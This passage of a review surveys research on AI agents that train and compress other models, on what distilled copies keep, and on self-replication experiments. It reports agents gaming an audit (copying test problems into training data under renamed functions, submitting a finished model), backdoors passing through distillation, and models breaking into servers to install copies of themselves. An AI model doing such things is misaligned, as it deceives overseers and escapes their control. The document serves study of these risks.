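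Agents often broke the rules. The audit raised 23 flags against five of the agents that Rank and colleagues tested later. Opus 4.6, the highest scorer, had the most, with 12 flags in 84 runs. In one run it copied test problems into its training data and renamed the functions, making the copying harder to spot. Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, failed to train Qwen3-1.7B and submitted Alibaba's finished version instead. GPT-5.1 Codex Max wrote early in one run that it must not use OpenAI's API to produce training data, but used it for that purpose several hours later. Rank and colleagues think the rule had probably dropped out of the text the agent could see.

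Some of this would be ordinary practice outside a test. Someone who wants a capable small model has no reason to forbid an agent from distilling a stronger model or starting with a finished open-weight model, so the 23.2% figure probably understates what the same agents could do for such a person. The cheating also means that people need to check an agent's report of its own success.

The same agent can score higher with better working methods. In *AutoTrainess*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) wrote down how experienced engineers plan experiments, prepare data, train, evaluate and keep records, and gave agents these procedures with ready-made scripts. On the same tests, though with a different Nvidia processor, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rose from 23.2% to 26.9%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a weaker agent, gained about twice as much, rising from 12.1% to 19.6%. The procedures and scripts depended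 on each other. With Qwen3-4B as the base model, GPT-5.4 scored 26.7% without any of the procedures and 32.6% with all of them, but only 20.2% when Yu and colleagues removed just the training scripts. Without the procedures for planning and record-keeping, it trained and evaluated 30 models instead of 111. Much of the difficulty seems to have been keeping a long experiment organized.

### A general model in 104 hours

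In *Athanor*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) set a harder task and provided far more computing power. The group, from ByteDance and three American universities, asked four agents to turn Qwen3-4B-Base into a single model that was good at mathematics, logic, programming, general knowledge, following instructions and multi-step tasks in a text game. All four agents ran on Claude Opus 5.5, and each had a server with eight processors. Their one-sentence goal was to raise the score on six tests, called the development suite, as far as possible. They could use 447 public datasets, from which the researchers had removed overlaps with the test questions. The agents could not call or download any other model. A hidden suite, which the agents did not know existed, tested the same six abilities with different questions.

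| Model | Development suite | Hidden suite |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 15.9 | 9.2 |
| The agents' model | 67.3 | 48.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 (official) | 66.5 | 47.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 (official, reasons at length) | 80.5 | 63.0 |

The agents' model and the official Instruct version are statistically indistinguishable on both suites. The agents never saw the hidden questions, so memorized answers cannot explain the result. On the development suite, the agents' model did better at programming and the text game, but scored 63.0 on logic, compared with 79.5 for the Instruct version. Under the shorter answer limits used during the experiment, it trailed the Instruct version by about four points, excluding the text game. The official reasoning version scored far higher than both.

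The agents reached this result in four stages. The scores below were also measured under the shorter limits, where the base model scored 16.1 and the official Instruct version scored 66.4.

Within the first hour, each agent put together 300,000 to 600,000 example answers covering all six abilities. It then fine-tuned the base model on them, as in distillation from text. The best of the resulting models scored 49.7.

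In reinforcement learning, the model writes a group of answers to each problem, and a program marks them. Training makes answers marked above the group's average more likely and those marked below it less likely. At first the model kept its main fault, which was a tendency to repeat itself until it ran out of space. This happened under greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token and which the scoring software used on five of the six tests. On the logic test, 292 of 500 answers ran out of space, and 238 of those were loops. In training, however, the model picked its tokens at random, so it rarely fell into loops and never got a low mark for them. One agent worked this out from the scored answers and changed the training code so that the model wrote a quarter of its answers greedily. Loops on a small validation set fell from 86 to 18, and that agent's model rose to 57.3. Its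 three teammates copied the change within six hours, and the best model from this stage scored 61.7.

**Merging.** Models trained from the same base can be combined by averaging their weights. An average of three agents' models scored 63.3. The agents then went past the average:

new weights = base + f · (merged − base)

Setting f = 1 gives the merged model, and f = 1.2 goes 20% further in the direction that training had moved the weights. Values of 1.2 to 1.3 raised the score to as much as 65.5, mostly by improving logic, though knowledge got somewhat worse. This step is simple arithmetic on the files and took almost no processor time.

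The agents used self-distillation to train the merged model on its own answers. The model wrote four answers to each training problem, and the agents trained it on the shortest correct one. Repeated rounds of this, with more averaging, gave the final score of 66.1.

The whole experiment cost about $11,800, including 9% for the agents' own model calls. The score passed 60 after about $2,400 had been spent, and the last six points cost about $8,000. Repeating only the winning model's training would cost much less than the original experiment. The training steps that Zhou and colleagues list for that model used about 640 of the experiment's 3,086 processor-hours, or roughly $2,200 at their rental price. The list leaves out a few steps, so the true cost is somewhat higher. These figures exclude what Alibaba spent on pre-training the base model that the agents started with.

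The ban on using other models also restricted the agents less than it seems to. All four chose the same public collection of reasoning texts as their main source, which its publishers had distilled from a stronger model. It made up 76–87% of the public data in each agent's first mixture. The result therefore shows what agents can build from public resources, including other people's distillation, not what a model can learn from itself alone. This is a problem for developers who want to prevent distillation, because once somebody publishes a strong model's answers, anyone can train on them without opening an account with the model's developer.

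The agents' research was competent but narrow. They looked at 43 of the 447 datasets and used 27. They never ran a controlled comparison of their main source with another, and they dropped two attempts to train on different data after these scored lower. Every stage used a known method, and the agents contributed by combining these methods and making repairs such as the one for loops. They were good at finding data with the wrong format or length but rarely checked whether the answers were correct. One agent noted that some of the supposedly correct answers looked like noise and planned a filter but never ran it.

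People also contributed more than the starting point. Zhou and colleagues built the software that ran the jobs and scored the models, and improved it after earlier trials. Their starter code scored 36.4 without any research. The agents shared no models until hour 15.8, when the operator told them that the best model from the whole team would count. This was one experiment with one small base model, so nobody knows how much the result would vary or whether the recipe works for larger models.

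### Research with and without a score

Like the agents described so far, the models in one of Anthropic's internal tests had a numerical measure of whether a change had helped. The test requires a model to make training code run faster. Anthropic reports that its models achieved a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025 and about 52 times in April 2026. These results show fast progress on this kind of work, although they are the company's own measurements on its own task, and the size of the speed-up depends heavily on how slow the original code was.

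Agents have done worse on research whose quality people must judge. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents handled all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are very few, but the outcome fits Athanor, where the agents carried out experiments well but tried few new ideas.

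This weakness matters less for compression than for most research, since the original model provides a standard for the smaller one.

### Agents that compress models

*CompressionBench* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six agents on shrinking three open-weight models to fit fixed memory limits. The models were Qwen3.8-27B and two mixture-of-experts models with about 120 billion parameters each. The tightest limits were 8 GiB (8.6 GB) for Qwen3.8-27B and 32 GiB for the others, a sixth to a seventh of their size at 16 bits. Each agent had eight hours, one processor and a library of research papers, and could use quantization, pruning, distillation or any other method. It also had to write the code that runs the compressed model.

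The agents got feedback in the form of perplexity, the exponential of a model's average cross-entropy on a text. A perplexity of 3 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among three equally likely tokens. The text came from the original model, so any rise in perplexity measures how far the compressed model has moved from the original. To pass, a compressed model also had to keep at least 80% of the original's accuracy on arithmetic, programming and trivia questions, a threshold the agents did not know.

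Of 36 compressed models, 29 passed, including all 18 under the looser limits. For the lowest-perplexity model in each of the six tasks, perplexity rose by 3.4% on average and accuracy fell from 79.6% to 77.3%. Under the tight limits, a standard method that uses the same number of bits for every weight got only about 5% of answers right. In all five cases where Zhong and colleagues could compare, the best agent's model also had lower perplexity than compressed versions that specialists had released. But accuracy was measured on 150 questions per model, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

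The compressed models were often slow. The best 12 GiB version of Qwen3.8-27B was slow because unpacking its weights took extra work. It generated 16.7 tokens per second, compared with 61.4 for the original and 74.6 for a released version of similar size. The agents' score did not include speed, and an agent with a different goal might produce faster models.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *QDA*, required their agent to produce models that run on existing software at full speed. The agent, again Claude Opus 5.5, designs a quantization recipe for each model, choosing the methods and their order. It then builds a candidate and receives the KL divergence between the candidate's token probabilities and the original's. This check takes minutes, while a full evaluation takes 23 to 86 processor-hours. Divergence is an imperfect guide to accuracy (the two ranked 82% of pairs of models in the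 same order), so the agent also has promising candidates write long answers. In one search, a change that had reduced the divergence by 30% left 12 of 191 answers cut off at the length limit, compared with 3 for the original model. The agent then trained the quantized model on its own long answers.

Across four models, the agent's recipes beat the best public ones by an average of 0.9 points with 4-bit weights and 2.2 points with 3-bit weights. Each search used 64 processor-hours and $19 to $75 worth of model calls. The largest model tested was GLM-5.3-Flash, an open-weight model with 320 billion parameters. The agent's 4-bit version kept 98.3% of the accuracy of the 8-bit release, while Nvidia's 4-bit version kept 96.9%. Losses were larger when a smaller model was reduced to fewer bits. At 3 bits, the accuracy of a model with 8 billion parameters fell from 45.6% to 40.0% with the agent's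 recipe and to 33.9% with the best public one.

Human engineering accounts for much of this success. Li and colleagues had built a library of 21 compatible methods. When they gave the same agent one of Nvidia's toolkits instead, its results were 0.5 to 1.3 points worse and in two of three cases fell below the best public recipe. Simple search algorithms using the 21-method library came within 0.1 points of the agent at 4 bits, though they did worse on the harder settings. But the agent also wrote training code that several recipes used, and it found and fixed errors in that code. *Agentic evolution of physically constrained foundation models* (2026) reports that an agent system went further, drawing on 164 published compression methods to produce two new ones, including a quantization method for mixtures of experts.

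### How close this comes to a model shrinking itself

These experiments show that a strong AI system can turn a raw model with 4 billion parameters into a useful one, and can shrink a much larger model to a fraction of its size with little measured loss. Claude Opus 5.5 trained and compressed other companies' open-weight models, and no agent in the experiments worked on its own weights. The 4-billion-parameter model Claude helped produce was at the level of a small product from July 2025.

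A frontier model would also have to shrink much further. Toner put the weights of a leading model at several terabytes, about a hundred times the memory of the gaming card described earlier. Going from 16 bits per weight to 2 bits makes the weights only eight times smaller. The rest of the reduction would have to come from pruning or from distillation into a much smaller student, and how much a student can retain is a separate question. Anthropic or OpenAI could run the full experiment, since they hold both the weights and the agents, but none of the published work does so. Zhong and colleagues also note that nobody has tested whether a compressed model can still compress the next one.

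## Experiments on what a smaller copy keeps and what it loses

Several research groups have measured what models lose as they shrink. Others have studied what happens to safeguards and whether a copy picks up traits nobody meant to pass on.

### One teacher and four students

The clearest series of measurements uses models that are now almost two years old. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of a reasoning model called R1 and of several smaller models distilled from it. R1 learned to reason mainly through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that this kind of training raised a precursor's score on AIME, a hard mathematics competition for American school students, from 15.6% to 77.9%. The smaller models learned from R1's outputs instead. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives results for four of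 them, all of which started as Qwen2.5 models from Alibaba:

| Model | Parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion per token | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

R1 is a mixture of experts with 671 billion parameters in total, so its 7-billion-parameter student is roughly a hundred times smaller. The student keeps 95% of R1's score on MATH but only 70% of R1's score on AIME, a harder set of competition problems. GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions with four possible answers, so guessing scores 25%. The 7-billion-parameter student scores about halfway between guessing and R1, and the smallest student scores not far above guessing.

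The smallest student model keeps most of R1's mathematical ability only on fairly easy problems. It still solves 84% of the MATH problems, but its AIME score is little more than a third of R1's.

A student of the same size would probably do better today. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, compared published scores of 30 open-weight models and found that GPQA Diamond scores rose about two points a month at constant size. But on Li's own test, which asks for obscure facts, newer models did no better than older ones of the same size.

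### Why facts are harder to shrink than reasoning

A rule for solving equations works on any number of equations, and a better training method can teach it to a smaller network. The year a museum opened can't be worked out from a rule, so a model has to store it. If the year could be any of 500, storing it takes about 9 bits (log₂ 500), however good the training method is.

Li wrote 1,400 questions that nobody can answer by reasoning, such as the founding years of little-known institutions and the research fields of little-known computer scientists. Across 93 open-weight models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, the share of correct answers followed a simple formula:

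accuracy = 0.159 · log₁₀(parameters) + constant

Accuracy falls by about 16 points with each tenfold cut in size, so a model a hundred times smaller would lose about 32. Li also examined 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026. Among models of the same size, accuracy rose by 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. For mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters predicted accuracy better than the number used for each token. Pruning experts should therefore reduce a model's knowledge even where it leaves its programming ability intact.

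Li, the paper's only author, works at a company, Pine AI. Another language model marked the answers, and models that more often admit ignorance score lower than their knowledge would justify. But SimpleQA, another test of factual recall, also shows a lack of progress among models of the same size, although Li had SimpleQA scores for only ten models.

### Bits per parameter

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured the storage limit directly. They invented people with random facts, wrote short biographies of them, and trained small models on this text alone. Each birth date is one of 12 × 28 × 200 = 67,200 possibilities, which takes about 16 bits (log₂ 67,200) to store. A birth city (200 possibilities), a university (300), a field of study (100) and an employer (263) take another 31 bits, for a total of about 47 bits per person, not counting the name.

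The models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. Quantizing the weights to 8 bits did not reduce this capacity, but quantizing to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

At 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, a model with 27 billion parameters could hold 54 billion bits, enough for about 1.2 billion of these invented people. After quantization to 4 bits per parameter, it could hold 18.9 billion bits, or about 400 million people. A model with half as many parameters at 8 bits each would take up the same 13.5 GB but hold 27 billion bits, so a smaller network with more precise weights stores more facts in the same amount of memory.

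Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, found a higher capacity, about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained models on strings of random tokens, which contain no patterns to learn, and calculated how many bits each trained model saved when encoding the strings. For example, a model with 6.86 million parameters stored 25.1 million bits, or 3.65 per parameter. They counted any information about the training text, while Allen-Zhu and Li counted facts. Both groups measured models far smaller than today's, so applying their figures to a 27-billion-parameter model is an extrapolation.

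A model also loses as much as these figures suggest only when it is storing nearly all the knowledge it can. The best compressed models in CompressionBench lost only about two points of accuracy, perhaps because ordinary models have spare capacity or because newer methods round better than the one Allen-Zhu and Li used. Still, a short test can miss the damage. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) reports that heavily quantized small models still write rare words they can no longer define.

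Small copies can hold a lot of knowledge despite their limited capacity. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that 14 billion bits, the capacity of a 7-billion-parameter model, exceeds the knowledge in English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. Real models of that size store much less, partly because they are trained on so much other text. In one experiment, mixing seven parts of worthless text with each part of useful text cut the useful knowledge a model stored to a twentieth. Someone who wants a small model for one subject can therefore choose training text that suits that subject.

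### When distillation beats ordinary training

A distiller also has to decide how good a teacher to use and how much to spend on the student. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and found a formula that predicts the student's error to within about 1%:

L_S = L_T + M · (A / N_S^α + B / D_S^β)^γ

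M = L_T^(−c₀) · (1 + (L_T / (d₁ · L̃_S))^(1/f₁))^(−c₁f₁)

L_S and L_T are the student's and teacher's cross-entropy on ordinary text, where lower is better. The student has N_S parameters and trains on D_S tokens. L̃_S is the cross-entropy the same student would reach by training on the same amount of text without a teacher. The remaining letters are positive constants that the researchers fitted to their results.

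The student's error is the teacher's error plus a penalty for imperfect imitation. The penalty shrinks if the student is larger or trains for longer. It also depends, through M, on how strong the teacher is compared with the student. A better teacher lowers L_T but raises M, because its predictions are harder to imitate, and for a small student the rise in M eventually outweighs the drop in L_T. This explains why improving the teacher can make the student worse. The teacher's size has no separate effect in the formula, since a large teacher and a small one with the same cross-entropy produce equally good students.

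The compute for the whole process is roughly

compute ≈ 3 · F(N_S) · D_S + F(N_T) · D_S + 3 · F(N_T) · D_T

where N_T and D_T are the teacher's parameters and training tokens, and F(N) is the number of operations a model with N parameters needs to process one token, about 2N. From left to right, the formula adds up training the student, running the teacher on the student's text, and training the teacher. As a made-up example, take a teacher with 400 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens, and a student with 4 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens. Training the teacher accounts for 99.7% of the compute. Someone who distills a model that already exists pays only the other 0.3%.

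Busbridge and colleagues conclude that distillation is more efficient than ordinary training only when the student's training budget is below a threshold that rises with the student's size, and the teacher already exists or has other uses. With enough text and compute, a model trained in the ordinary way always catches up. Distillation can therefore bring a model of a given size close to its performance limit with less text and compute, but it does not raise that limit.

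People who copy somebody else's model usually meet both conditions, since they have little compute and the developer has already trained the teacher. However, the students in these experiments learned during pre-training from the teacher's full probabilities, which customers of a closed model cannot get. In addition, the formula predicts how well a model continues English web text, which is only loosely related to how well it programs or reasons.

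### Breadth and narrow skills

In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI doubts that a student could match its teacher's broad range of capabilities at a hundredth of the size. Its evidence, which it calls patchy, suggests that distillation can cut the compute for a broadly capable model severalfold, but probably not tenfold. OpenAI's "mini" models, for example, plausibly have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from. In direct comparisons, people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, but mini models often do worse on questions that require a lot of knowledge.

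A smaller copy can be dangerous without keeping the original's breadth. A model used to break into computers, for example, doesn't need to remember when museums opened. Epoch AI expects distillation to reduce the compute needed for narrow skills by much more than for broad ones. In the R1 series, it cut the pre-training compute needed for a given MATH score by several orders of magnitude.

The minimum size of such a model probably depends on how much the skill relies on method rather than stored facts. Finding a flaw in a program resembles mathematics, because the model has the code and a test run shows whether the attack works. Advising on an unusual laboratory procedure depends more on memory. But a model with a search tool or a folder of documents can look up published facts, so poor recall is a weaker obstacle than Li's results suggest. Difficult problems may be a bigger obstacle, since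 the small R1 students lost far more on AIME than on the easier MATH benchmark.

### Refusals and removed knowledge

Developers usually teach a model to refuse dangerous requests in post-training. DeepSeek, for instance, collected 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe, trained a separate model to tell the two apart, and used its scores in R1's reinforcement learning. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, point out that this kind of training discourages a model from using a capability but leaves the capability in the weights. People who have the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing, whether they hold an exact copy, a smaller copy or a legally downloaded open-weight model.

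Copying can also weaken refusals by accident. Quantization keeps the same network, so refusals should mostly survive along with everything else, but developers have to test for this separately, since a model that never refused anything could have passed CompressionBench. With distillation, the result depends on the training examples. If a student trains only on solutions to mathematics problems, its examples contain no refusals, so any it makes will probably come from the model it started as.

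A safeguard would last longer if the model lacked the dangerous knowledge. Unlearning methods try to remove knowledge from a finished model, but existing ones mostly suppress it, and a little further training brings it back. Lee and colleagues showed why with small models of 100 million parameters. They trained one on English and Korean and another, the "oracle", on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the oracle's outputs until the two behaved almost identically. When they trained it on Korean text again, it relearned the language quickly. But a student model that started from random weights and learned to match the oracle's outputs then learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did.

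Outside the laboratory there is no oracle to imitate, so Lee and colleagues applied three existing unlearning methods to the bilingual model and distilled the results into students with random starting weights. These students also relearned much more slowly than the models that had only been through unlearning. To save compute, the researchers then tried damaging the unlearned model instead of starting again from nothing:

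new weights = (1 − α) · unlearned weights + α · β · random noise

The method repairs the damaged network by distilling the unlearned model into it. A stronger setting takes more compute but makes the removal more durable. At the strongest setting, the removal was as durable as retraining from scratch on perfectly filtered data, but the method used only 60–80% as much compute and needed labels for only 0.01% of the pre-training text.

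The results were less impressive on a real model, Google's Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters. Lee and colleagues tested it with questions that serve as a proxy for knowledge useful in biological and cyber attacks. Their method made relearning harder but lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 4.88%. Other methods had a similar trade-off between the two. The researchers suspect they did too little distillation, since they used only 0.015% as much text as Google used in pre-training.

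A developer that already distills its large models could add unlearning at little extra cost, making the small model it publishes harder to misuse. This would not stop outsiders who distill the original model before unlearning is applied, or who start from an open-weight student that already has the knowledge being removed.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Lee's experiments suggest that a student learns only what the teacher's outputs demonstrate. Cloud and colleagues found an exception in 2025, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeat the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They instruct the teacher that it loves cats, then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators, and train the student on the rest. The student starts as the same model without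 the instruction. After training, it names cats more often than before when asked for its favourite animal.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect in several OpenAI models and in Qwen2.5-7B. According to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), traits also pass through code and written reasoning. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) warns that a student could inherit harmful behaviour from a teacher even if every training example is safe.

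The usual explanation assumes that teacher and student start from the same weights, θ. Suppose that acquiring the trait moved the teacher to θ + Δ, where Δ is small. On any input, its outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ, where J is the matrix that records how each output responds to each weight. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

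Δ · JᵀJΔ = ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

A square cannot be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher's change, and usually moves it closer, whatever the training data are about. The guarantee fails if the student starts from different weights, because its J is then different. The argument also covers only one step, while real training takes thousands.

Later experiments reproduced the effect, but not reliably. In Nief and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about animals before training. After training on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers when the conversation opened with the same standard instruction as in training, but in only 12.9% without that instruction.

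The training method also matters. Researchers often use LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to them. Nief and colleagues found that the effect first grew and then shrank as they gave the correction more freedom, and that it disappeared when they trained all the weights. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) also found that the effect is typically absent when all the weights are trained. However, Feng, Springer and colleagues restored it by penalizing large changes, so LoRA is not the only cause. More training data also strengthened the effect.

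Researchers disagree about whether the two models must share a starting point. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* holds that transfer succeeds mainly when they do. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), which appeared four months later, reports transfer between models that differ in starting weights, training text, size or architecture. A shared starting point seems helpful but not strictly necessary.

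Complicated traits are harder to pass on than simple ones. In *Subliminal Steering* (2026), the standard procedure produced meaningful transfer in only one of four models, and it failed for the statement "AI is superior to humans". *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) used faithful paraphrases of ordinary text instead of numbers and found strong transfer for two of five animal preferences.

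Access to the teacher's probabilities strongly affects what a student inherits. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student based on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B picked up a skill its teacher had learned by training on unrelated word lists, when it saw the teacher's probabilities for the most likely tokens at each position. When it saw only the teacher's text, it did worse than always guessing the average answer. The paper also reports that backdoors, hidden behaviours triggered by a particular input, can pass from teacher to student. Developers who distill their own models have access to these probabilities, so they are more exposed to this kind of inheritance than outsiders who collect answers through an API.

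### Would copies share the original's goals?

An exact copy has whatever goals the original has, and a quantized copy probably does too. A pruned copy that its developer repairs by distillation starts with part of the teacher's weights and usually learns from the teacher's full output probabilities. These are good conditions for subliminal learning, so harmless training text may still produce a harmful small model. A student that an outsider trains on plain text, starting from a different open-weight model, is the least likely to inherit anything beyond what the text shows.

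Copies inherit some accidental features of the original. Li looked at obscure questions that both models in a pair got wrong. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro gave the same wrong answer to 56% of them, while the typical figure for models from different companies was zero. Some of these comparisons used only a dozen or so questions. Shared mistakes are evidence that two models are related, but we can't infer much about the models' goals from them.

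Most experiments on subliminal learning concern a fondness for some animal. Such a preference fades when the opening instruction changes, so it is far from a goal that a model pursues across many situations. For distilled students, this gives some support to Salib's argument that a capable model would hesitate to build a successor, because the teacher could not count on the student's goals. Exact or quantized copies, by contrast, could work towards the same end without exchanging messages, because each would tend to respond to the same situation in the same way.

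## Experiments in which models copy themselves to other machines

A model can spread as an exact copy without any new research if it has access to its own weights and to another computer that can run them. Researchers distinguish capability (whether a model can copy itself) from propensity (whether it tries to on its own initiative). Capability alone is enough for a criminal who wants an AI worm (a program that copies itself from one computer to the next), because he can tell the model to spread.

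To copy itself to another machine, a model has to get access to the machine, move its weights there, start the copy and keep it running. It also has to bring its harness, the program that carries out the model's commands and returns the results. Without a harness, the copy could write text but not act. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, an early evaluation by Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, gave the name "autonomous replication and adaptation" to a wider set of abilities: acquiring resources, making copies and adapting to new challenges.

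### Copying to a machine the model can already use

*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai, 2025) tested whether models could make a working copy of themselves once they had access to a second machine. The researchers told each model to copy itself but not how. The model had to log in, install missing software, transfer its files, and start the weights and the harness with the right settings. An attempt counted as a success only if the copy then responded to queries. The researchers used open-weight models because a copied harness for a closed model would still depend on the developer's server.

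Eleven of the 32 models succeeded in copying themselves. The smallest of these, with 14 billion parameters, succeeded in 10% of its attempts, and one with 123 billion parameters succeeded in 70%. Each model had only ten attempts, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at roughly 2–40% and 40–89%.

These models were well behind the leading ones of the time. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had tested stronger models on parts of the replication process and reported that the models could do only a few of those parts. Pan and colleagues object that the companies published too little about their harnesses for anyone to repeat the tests. The harness Pan and colleagues used made the model state at every turn what it still lacked and plan three steps ahead.

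The two machines, one running the original and the other the copy, were containers (isolated environments) on a single physical server. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, a commentary, raises a similar reservation about an earlier Fudan paper. In the Fudan paper, two models with about 70 billion parameters succeeded in 50% and 90% of attempts, but they only had to make running copies on a separate filesystem. Neither experiment tested whether a model could find and get into a stranger's machine.

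### Testing the steps separately

In 2025, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues published *RepliBench* at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models. *RepliBench* divides replication into obtaining computing resources, getting weights out of a developer's systems, installing a copy, and keeping access to the machine. The team tested seven frontier models, which were good at obtaining resources, for example by navigating a cloud provider's website, but had trouble installing copies and keeping access. One of the hardest tasks required a copy to make a further copy on another machine.

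The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of 20 groups of tasks. But this score is the probability that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it equals

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

and it passes 50% when p is only about 7%. A model also has to complete all the steps in sequence, and the institute does not claim that one that passes every separate task could do so.

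According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), the institute reported that measured capability for self-replication rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. A score of 60% does not mean that a model has a 60% chance of escaping.

### Breaking in and then copying

Air and colleagues, at the non-profit Palisade Research, combined the steps in more than 1,000 runs, telling a model to break into a server, obtain a login and install a working copy of a model with its harness. The server ran a web application with a single deliberate security flaw. The prompt gave the server's address, but the model had to find the flaw and work out how to use it. Once an open-weight model had broken in, it started a second agent to do the copying, which kept each session within the amount of text the model could handle.

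| Model | Weights copied | Runs without refusal / all runs | Working copies | Success rate without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | its own | 25 / 26 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | its own | 31 / 31 | 4 | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | its own | 47 / 124 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | its own | 48 / 59 | 16 | 33% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen's | 47 / 50 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen's | 85 / 127 | 0 | 0% |
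| GPT-5.4 | Qwen's | 36 / 82 | 12 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen's | 36 / 36 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen's | 37 / 43 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen's | 36 / 40 | 29 | 81% |

Only the Qwen models copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models ran on their developers' servers and had no access to their own weights, so they installed the 122-billion-parameter Qwen model instead. The Claude and GPT results suggest what open-weight models might do once they are equally capable. The success rate rose from 6% for a Claude model released in May 2025 to 81% for one released in February 2026. Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-5.4 had the same success rate, but with so few runs the true rate for either could be between just over 20% and just under 50%.

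When the models failed, it was usually after they had gotten into the server. Claude Opus 4.5 took full control of it in all 37 runs without a refusal and started a copy in 26, but only six of those copies responded. Qwen3.6-27B took control 28 times and moved the weights 27 times, but started only 16 copies. Air and colleagues attribute most failures after the second agent took over to timeouts or sessions that grew too long, and expect better harnesses to fix some of them.

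The researchers also tested whether a copy could make the next one. Among runs without a refusal, 9% of those starting from a successful copy of the 122-billion-parameter model produced a second working copy, and 6% of those at the next stage produced a third. Multiplying these rates by the 19% success rate at the first stage gives about a one-in-a-thousand chance of completing all three stages without a retry.

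Air and colleagues tested Qwen3.6-27B on rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. After a single starting prompt, the model broke into three machines in turn in 2 hours 41 minutes. Each machine had a different flaw, and each new copy of the model launched the next attack. The researchers had set up every machine with a suitable processor and entered the address of the next target. This single chain shows that a model can spread this way, but not how often it would.

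### How much the easy targets matter

Real servers usually have several layers of defence, such as filters for suspicious requests and software that detects intruders, but the test servers had none. Each web application also stored a login for the whole server, which Air and colleagues admit is rare in practice. They expect the main obstacle outside the laboratory to be finding machines that are reachable, vulnerable and powerful enough, but they did not test this. However, they also did not train any model for the task or tune the prompts for particular open-weight models, so a determined attacker might get better results.

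Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist, compared the test servers to "soft jelly". Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* quotes him as saying the results might look much less frightening in a company with even a medium level of monitoring. Sending 100 GB through the network for every new machine would also attract attention. Experts interviewed in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more worried about criminals using AI agents to automate familiar attacks than about models spreading on their own.

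O'Reilly's point about traffic is persuasive for an ordinary office network, but weaker for the places where a large model could run. Air and colleagues note that people who work with AI often move files of this size and start new models. They also note that each copy took 30 to 60 minutes, while companies take a median of 10 days to detect an intrusion. The argument also depends on the size of the model, and a 27-billion-parameter model at 4 bits takes up only 13.5 GB.

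### Why size matters

The 122-billion-parameter Qwen model took up about 119 GB and needed two H100s, which together rent for $5 to $8 an hour. Qwen3.6-27B needed one A100, an older data-centre processor with 80 GB of memory, at $1 to $2 an hour. A worm can run a full copy only on machines with this kind of hardware. Few servers exposed to the internet have it, so each reduction in model size increases the number of possible hosts.

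Transferring a 119 GB model takes about 16 minutes at 1 Gbit/s, so a smaller model would save at most that much transfer time. Much of the rest of the 30 to 60 minutes the process takes is spent breaking into the other machine, installing software and getting the copy to run, and a smaller model still requires these steps.

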